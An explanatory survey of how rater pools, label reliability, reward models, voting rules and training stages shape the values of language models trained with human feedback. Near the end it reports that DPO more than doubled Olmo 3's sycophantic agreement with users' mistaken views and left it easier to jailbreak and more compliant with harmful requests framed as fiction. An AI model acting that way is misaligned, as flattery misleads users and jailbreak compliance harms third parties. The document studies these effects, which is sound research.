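The models could write such answers. Under ordinary sampling, a set of four answers included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The team used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see disagreement that a single label would hide.

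### What raters are for

Whether a pool of raters is biased depends on what the raters are supposed to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, on behalf of a population, how the system should behave.

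| Role | Whom to recruit | When the pool is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | When its labels depart from the designers' views |
| Evidence about a fact | Experts, or people placed to notice different harms | When it lacks relevant knowledge or experience |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | When its answers misstate what the community thinks |
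| Authority | A random, representative sample | When part of the population has no fair share in the decision |

Suppose a pool of young graduates judges whether a joke about religion is offensive. If their job is to apply the designers' standard, their age doesn't matter as long as they do so. If the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, the lack of older people is a sampling error, which statistical weighting might correct. If the raters have the authority to decide what counts as offensive, leaving older people out is unfair even if older people would have given the same answers. In that case, the designers must also have agreed to accept verdicts they dislike.

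Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, because OpenAI selected contractors who agreed with its researchers. On that reading, the contractors' demographics are not a problem in themselves, and the relevant criticism is that a few researchers set the standard. Anthropic's early work fits the evidence role better because, as Coyne points out, its crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and Anthropic did not filter them by agreement.

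Real projects mix the roles, sometimes in conflicting ways. OpenAI's question about cultural groups makes sense if contractors know things the researchers don't, but rejecting people who disagree with the researchers can remove that knowledge. Coyne also warns that a company could present its raters as the public's voice while still overruling them, and so appear to shed responsibility for the outcome. He recommends putting different questions to different groups. For example, a developer might ask doctors whether medical advice is accurate and ask a representative sample how blunt it should be.

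### Whether a label records a preference

All three roles depend on labels expressing judgments that raters actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels do not. They draw on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes.

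Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a rater's values. A non-attitude, a label given without any underlying preference, reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, reveals something but might change with the wording. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Carelessness and confusion about the task can also produce labels that reflect no preference. Repeating a question helps to detect most of these problems, but it can miss differences in how raters interpret the question. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may answer as consistently as one who takes it to mean "informative".

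Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one participant had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 inconsistent cases with exactly the same prompt, answer and model, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a genuine preference. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole. Participants usually saw each answer beside others, so a score may partly reflect how the answer compared with them.

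In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

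That shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label, but not that the new labels are better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the rating scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model, and they could not use demographics, ideology or psychological traits to predict which raters would be inconsistent. They also accept that raters often have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, which covers much ordinary RLHF data. Their argument is stronger for contested moral and political questions, where a representative sample doesn't solve the problem if most of its members have no settled view.

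Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that one person's labels might also vary because sustained exposure to distressing material could make raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In one illustration, 20% of labels come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because it always runs in the same direction.

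If raters preferred the comforting answer 53 to 47, the Bradley–Terry formula would give it a reward advantage of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply that answer's odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. A small bias in labels could therefore become a large one in behaviour, but nobody has measured whether the initial bias exists. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose work differs from ranking a chatbot's answers.

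The paper presents only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. An auditor with rater records could check whether raters' choices drift during a session or after many distressing prompts, after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes. Stable choices would weaken the hypothesis. Outsiders seldom have these records, but they can compare how finished models respond to prompts about grief or crisis and to neutral ones. Extra comfort only on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but it would fit a developer's deliberate decision to be gentle with distressed users equally well.

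### Whether raters' views reach the model

Santurkar and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), put American poll questions to language models and compared the answers with those of demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left, and people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected poorly.

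Zhang and colleagues later tested everyday requests, such as writing help and travel advice, instead of poll questions. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 prompts, and an AI judge placed 21 models' answers on the same value scales. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression quarter of the map, which held only 41% of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so the values a model expresses depend partly on the language of the prompt, even when its weights stay the same.

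This resemblance does not show what caused it. If each developer's raters determined its model's values, we might expect models from different developers to differ more than these did. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found a similar pattern in content moderation. Models from Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed much the same mismatch with demographic groups. The paper attributes this similarity to the tasks or to pretraining text. In one comparison, however, different models were closest to different groups.

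Researchers also disagree about how well raters' demographics predict their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding demographic traits did not improve predictions of who would call a text toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) used the same dataset and reached a different conclusion. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites a later test by Orlikowski and colleagues in which raters' demographics again did not improve predictions, this time from a fine-tuned Llama model. If age and nationality predict labels poorly, balancing a rater pool on those traits will change its average label less than people might expect.

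Raters' traits might also pass into a model through conversations unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect between models. They had a model that favored owls generate lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point, and a human rater and a language model do not share one.

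One small experiment with human raters tested whether tuning a model on one country's preferences moves it toward that country's public opinion. It used DPO rather than RLHF, and tuned a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model for each of the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 preference pairs per country from PRISM's unguided conversations. No copy was reliably closer to public opinion in its own raters' country than in the others. All four, including the Chilean and Mexican copies, were closer to American and British opinion. The American and British copies differed slightly in habits such as the use of colons, but a classifier could tell their writing apart only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A test this small could easily miss a weak effect, and it doesn't show what effect ratings of political or moral answers would have.

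### What the written guidelines decide

Some argue that raters mostly apply company policy, whereas much of the worry about their demographics assumes that they express their own views. For example, OpenAI told raters in its final evaluation that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" need not be the American one. An American and a Filipino who both follow these rules will choose the same answer even if their own assumptions differ.

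Some of InstructGPT's behaviour seems to come from the instructions given to the contractors who rated its outputs. Its answer to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging was common partly because they had told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility". They did not test this by retraining the model on ratings made under different instructions.

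If guidelines matter more than raters, changing the raters while keeping the guidelines should make little difference. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Raters from outside the training group liked InstructGPT about as much as those inside it. OpenAI also divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models' accuracy in predicting preferences differed by less than three percentage points between raters inside and outside the training groups. But all these raters came from the same two vendors, and few of the prompts touched on values.

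The opposite test keeps the same pool of raters and changes their instructions. Anthropic came close to this by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. A reward model trained on one kind did worse than chance on the other, so changing the question can evidently reverse a label even with the same raters. But opposite questions are an extreme case, and two versions of a harmlessness policy might produce much more similar labels.

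Even detailed guidelines leave some judgments to the raters. InstructGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions, yet they still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Coyne argues that asking for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers does not tell raters whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Researchers could better isolate the effect of guidelines by giving raters in several countries the same contested answers, assigning detailed guidelines to a random half of the raters, and training a model on each set of labels. Comparing PRISM with InstructGPT does not isolate that effect, because the two projects also differed in their raters and prompts.

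Where policy does decide the label, whose preferences a model carries depends more on who writes the policy than on who the raters are. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence without having authority, because OpenAI still decided what to change. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave the public a more direct part. It gathered people's views on Polis, a platform for online deliberation, turned them into written principles and fine-tuned a model to follow them. Participants could shape the model without rating any of its answers, although a language model then had to interpret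 their principles in each case.

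## What a reward model keeps of its raters' judgments

Raters influence the policy only through the reward model's scores. A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps that model's leanings. It also gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether the raters disagreed. The policy may therefore learn to behave differently from how the raters wanted, even if every rater was careful and consistent.

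### "Freedom" and "Love"

A reward model's leanings are easier to measure than a chatbot's, because it scores any answer a researcher supplies. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models from near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. One developer had trained both a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

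In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) combined the search with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, and includes words such as "success" and "capability". The other covers communion, or relationships with other people, and includes words such as "friends" and "love". The researchers gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded how each model ranked the listed words.

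The six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The difference was moderate. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

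These ten models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for words like "families", but it levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed.

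More data reduced the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. With sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second source, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. Anthropic's 2022 project had more than that, about 140,000. But a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, still differed clearly from the Llama-based one even with the largest set. A large difference also remained between a Llama and Gemma pair that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

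The difference was already present in the language models themselves. Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama gave agency words relatively more probability than Gemma did. Christian and colleagues also used the rearranged formula behind DPO to calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama through RLHF. This reward is proportional to log(π_Llama / π_Gemma), which they weighted by the two models' average probability for each token so that tokens improbable under both models did not dominate. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

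In the formula for the ideal policy, π_ref × exp(r/β), pretraining affects both the reference model, π_ref, and the reward, r, which is supposed to carry the raters' preferences. Weakening the KL penalty reduces the influence of the reference model but does not remove the bias in the reward. A developer who borrows an open reward model, as the Amazon team did for Rufus-Air, may also import the biases of its base model.

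The experiment shows that identical feedback can produce reward models with different values, but it is unclear how much this would change answers to ordinary prompts. Preference datasets probably contain few questions about the greatest thing ever, so the comparisons provided little information about how to score these words, and the base model's tendencies could persist. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and they did not use the reward models to train a policy.

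### Fit with groups and with individual labels

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested how closely the scores of seven open reward models match the opinions of different demographic groups, using American poll questions and PRISM. For each question, Elle used each reward model to score every available answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the fit with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the reward models. The fit varied more between models than between groups.

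The order of the groups was fairly consistent, however, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 on the poll questions. The groups that fitted best on those questions were people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues had found that some models tuned with human feedback leaned left. Part of the pattern may come from the method, since a reward model whose scores barely differ gives every answer a similar percentage and so best fits the most evenly divided groups, whatever its raters thought.

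Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This rarely improved the fit with that group and often made it worse. A developer therefore can't count on a prompt to make an existing reward model represent other people.

A more basic test is whether a reward model reproduces the labels it trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, using 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An earlier version that had not trained on these pairs gave the higher score to the human's choice 57% of the time. Training on them raised this to 74%. The finished model still scored 26% of the pairs against the human label, including 8% that the earlier version had scored correctly.

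Some of those labels may have been poor. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 assess the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, and on only 34% of those where neither did. GPT-4 and the reward model can share a mistake, so this doesn't prove that the humans were wrong. But no reward model can match every label when raters disagree. If Anthropic's crowdworkers disagreed with each other as often as OpenAI's contractors seem to have, even a reward model that always sided with the majority would contradict about one label in six.

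The training taught the model much of what Anthropic intended. With other features held constant, harmless text scored 0.85 points below harmful text before training and 2.09 points above it afterwards. The bonus for eloquent writing fell from 1.40 points to 0.81.

### One score for people who disagree

Even a reward model with no leanings of its own has to turn conflicting judgments into one ranking. Suppose that 55% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. If raters compare all pairs equally often, these are the win rates:

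| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B has the highest average, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons will score it highest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit scores B 0.53 points above A, which predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. Without C, A wins 55% of the comparisons, and the best fit scores it 0.20 points above B.

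Reinforcement learning then magnifies these small gaps. If the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy will give B about 200 times as often as A when C was among the compared answers. When C wasn't, the policy will give A about seven times as often as B, even though the raters' opinions of A and B are the same in both cases.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to a divided population ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to alignment, gives a short proof. When the loss is smallest, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise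 changing its score would improve the fit. In the example, B's predicted win rates are 63% against A and 82% against C, which average 72.5%. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model is trained on a few comparisons per prompt and has to generalize from other prompts, so it follows the Borda count only roughly.

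There is a case for B, because no rater ranks it last, while 45% rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower majority support. The usual criticism is that this rewards bland answers, because an answer that some people love and others hate will lose to one that everyone finds tolerable.

The influence of C is harder to defend because it depends on how many versions of C the language model happens to sample. If the model writes C twice in slightly different words, B's average win rate rises to 82% while A's stays at 55%. Such chance repeats can change the scores and, through them, the policy.

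Under the Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely ranked B below C, the average win rates would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A would come first. Hired raters who follow guidelines may have little reason to do this, but misreporting could be a bigger risk for a company that trains on its users' feedback.

Developers often collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. They may think of this only as a way to remove noise, but it can also change the result. With only the majority verdicts, A wins both its contests and comes first, B wins one, and C wins none. The method amounts to a different voting rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win.

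### How far average welfare can fall

Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but give little information about how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of federal aid for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while a few students lose information they need to pay for college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

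*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large the loss can be. It gives each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assumes that a user prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s(u(y₁) − u(y₂))). A higher s means that people more reliably pick the answer that is better for them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. With a distortion of 2, users could get only half the average utility that was possible.

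Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

even with an unlimited number of users. This is about 1.3 when s is 2 and about 2.5 when s is 5. It may seem odd that the loss grows as people choose more reliably, but hesitation carries information. Someone who is nearly indifferent will sometimes pick the worse answer, which reveals that little was at stake. When everyone chooses with near certainty, mild and strong preferences look the same.

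RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. Without a KL limit, its distortion grows at least in proportion to s, at roughly twice the minimum rate, and at most with the square of s. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer, Z, that the reference model almost never writes. The KL limit stops the policy from learning to write Z, so it must choose between X and Y. Most users value X a little and Y not at all, while a tiny minority values only Y. Both answers nearly always lose to Z, but Y loses slightly less often because its few supporters value it highly, so it gets the higher score. When s is 10, one such supporter in 5,000 users is enough to put Y ahead, even though X's average utility is then about 500 times Y's.

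Haghtalab returned to the problem in 2026 with different co-authors, including Oko and Ulichney. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, which cap how extreme a score can be. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference model gives. In a representative case, the distortion is roughly proportional to s × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of that mismatch. If the comparisons contain an answer up to 20 times as often as the reference model gives it, B is about 3. When the two distributions match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

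The disagreement is therefore mostly about which conditions are realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic collected comparisons of their own models' answers, which should have kept the mismatch small. A team that uses someone else's reward model can be less sure of this, because that reward model learned from other models' answers. Both analyses also treat one prompt at a time and leave out generalization errors, such as biases that a reward model inherits from its base model.

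### Alternatives to a single score

Alternatively, a reward model can predict a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output either a mean and a variance for each answer or a probability for each of several score levels. A wide spread indicates that the score depends on something missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labelling which was which. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data revealed the conflict between the two sets of judgments.

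A developer can then reward answers for their worst plausible score instead of their average. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The version with several score levels did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their average score, and 13% when they were ranked by their worst plausible score. With either ranking, it picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These figures describe only the reward models, since the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

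Comparisons don't fully determine such a range. In the mean-and-variance version, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad" to supply some of the missing information. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that several answers to a prompt may be acceptable. Raters who must choose between two good answers will split, just as they would over a conflict of values, so the spread could represent either.

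A second approach is to learn separate preferences for different groups. In the example with A, B and C, a developer who could tell the two camps apart could give A to one and B to the other, so everyone would get their first choice. Overlapping groups make this harder, because ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, too many to train a separate model for each. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) devised an algorithm that trains a single policy to take a user's groups into account. The algorithm matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, and does better for groups whose members mostly agree.

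They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under the best method that ignores groups. Coffee is an easy test, and the approach works only if the developer knows which groups a user belongs to and those groups predict what the user wants. The mixed evidence on how well demographics predict raters' labels suggests that age and nationality may not be enough. A user's settings and past conversations might be better predictors.

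Developers can also choose a voting rule openly instead of accepting the Borda count by default. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Copeland's rule that Ge and colleagues designed in 2024 for reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a compact reward model for each person and then combining their rankings with a rule the developer chooses, so that the developer could change the rule without retraining the rest of the system.

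Nash learning from human feedback, the group-blind method in the coffee test, does not use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers would not lose on average to those of any other permitted policy in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, whichever pairs the raters compared. In the example it would always give A, with or without C, and 45% of users would always get the answer they like least. If A's supporters only slightly prefer it to B and its opponents detest it, average welfare would be higher under B, the Borda count's choice. The comparisons can't show whether this is the case, because they don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

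## Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3: which training stage sets a model's values

Raters and voting rules can shape a model's values only as far as preference training still changes them. In most recipes that training comes after SFT, which may already have determined how the model talks about abortion or immigration. Two studies tracked expressed values across training stages. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 and found that most of the change in expressed values happened during SFT. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) examined Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released at every training stage along with its training data, and found large changes during both SFT and preference optimization.

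### Measuring stances during training

Bhatia and colleagues selected 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One of them is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points in training, the model wrote five answers of up to 256 tokens to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic and treated the three averages as the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

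They describe a change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the share v of one stance s over a training phase:

M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s).

Drift time is the fraction of the phase's steps that pass before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A magnitude of 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09 means that a share rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the steps.

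Those are the actual figures for neutral answers about immigration when the team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On abortion, the neutral share rose by 0.73. When the team fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, the neutral share on immigration barely moved and support rose by 0.15.

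The models copied the stances in their training data. Of the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 63% were neutral, while 62% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive. The pattern also held for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and for Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the size of the shifts varied by topic. The change may have been even faster than the measured drift times, because the team saved only about 11 copies of the model per run and so could not record a drift time below 0.09. For WildChat, the first copy came after 500 updates, or 64,000 training examples.

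### Why ordinary comparisons changed little

The researchers then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of two answers and trains the model until the preferred answer's average is higher by a set margin. The researchers used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers from many models. Each dataset had about 61,000 comparisons. Only PPO on Anthropic's data counts as RLHF in the strict sense.

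Stances usually moved much less in preference training than in SFT. After the small Llama was fine-tuned on WildChat, training it on UltraFeedback lowered the share of neutral answers on abortion by 0.05 with PPO, 0.13 with DPO and 0.10 with SimPO. Anthropic's data gave similar results. On climate change, however, SimPO lowered the neutral share by 0.24, almost as much as SFT had raised it. SFT had drawn most of its new neutral answers from opposition, and SimPO turned them into support, so the model did not return to its original stance.

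Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the lack of a value gap, meaning a difference in stance between the chosen and the rejected answer. The distance between the two answers' stance probabilities was close to zero for most pairs in both datasets, and the answers often differed only in style or tone. Zhang and colleagues had found the same limit with their GPT-4o judge, whose choices changed little when the answers expressed similar values.

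To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large gap. For 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. The table shows how far the share of the preferred stance moved in the small Llama after SFT on WildChat:

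| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO could override what SFT had taught. Asked whether abortion should be legal in all circumstances, the SFT model replied that it had no personal opinions. After DPO on the supportive version of the preference data, its answer began "As an AI, I support the right to access" safe, legal care. Bhatia and colleagues write that models only partly adopt stances through DPO if they rarely took them after SFT. That fits the immigration results, but on abortion the share of answers expressing opposition rose by 0.90, so at least 90% of answers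 must have expressed it after DPO.

### Did the algorithm make the difference?

The table seems to show that PPO preserves a model's values and DPO changes them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they saw larger shifts when they weakened the penalty. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because their usual coefficient was only 0.05. With that coefficient, if one answer's reward were higher than another's by 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of choosing it over the other by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. PPO barely moved the model, so training must have stopped far short of that ideal.

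The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, probably also played a part. The team followed published recommendations for each method, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO also changed the model less than DPO did, even though it has no reference model to limit the change. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

The effect of PPO also depended on the starting model. PPO had little effect on the small Llama and Qwen models trained on WildChat, but a large effect on those trained on Alpaca. When the preferred answers opposed the topic, PPO raised the Alpaca-trained models' opposition by 0.16 to 0.54, and it changed opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The paper reports identical magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen, probably because of a copying error, so these figures may describe only one of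 them.

The difference may arise because a WildChat model nearly always declines to take sides, so it writes few opposing answers for PPO to reward. An Alpaca model states opinions more freely. DPO doesn't depend on what the model writes, because the dataset supplies both the preferred and rejected answers.

### Olmo 3 from one stage to the next

Sun and colleagues used a broader measure of values, published by Jifan Zhang and others in 2025. It has 43,960 queries, each inviting an answer that favours one of two values, drawn from a list of 265 that includes "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample answers to each query, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly supporting each value. Using these as a guide, another language model scored Olmo's answer from 0 to 6 on both values. The value with the higher score won that query, and Sun and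 colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the wins into a ranking of all 265 values.

They applied the test to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of five training stages: pretraining, SFT on reasoning examples, a second round of SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The ranking changed most in the second round of SFT and in DPO. It changed less in the first round of SFT, so the earliest post-training stage doesn't necessarily have the largest effect. It changed least in reinforcement learning, perhaps because a program that checks answers doesn't reward any particular values.

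Safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during SFT, whose data included examples written for safety. They fell during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) also found that DPO on Olmo's preference data left a model easier to jailbreak than its SFT version. Ai2 reports that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction.

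Little of this can come from human raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Ai2 built 125,000 of the comparison pairs by taking the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The paper also reports that Olmo's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a user's mistaken view) more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training on only the large-versus-small pairs, so the choice of data mattered even with the same algorithm.

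### Predicting a change from the data

If the preference data caused these changes, we should be able to predict them before training. Sun and colleagues tried this using the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. For each pair in the DPO dataset, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They also used sample answers that expressed each value to derive a direction for it in the same space. The dot product of a pair's difference and a value's direction measures how strongly the pair favours that value, and the average over the dataset predicts which values will rise or fall relative to the others.

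For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and actual orders of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the team's longer account, reports that using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. Some of Olmo's safety-related values fell after it was trained on a narrow dataset of buggy code. Activations predicted this moderately well, but a comparison of the texts' meanings did not, because the prompts looked harmless.

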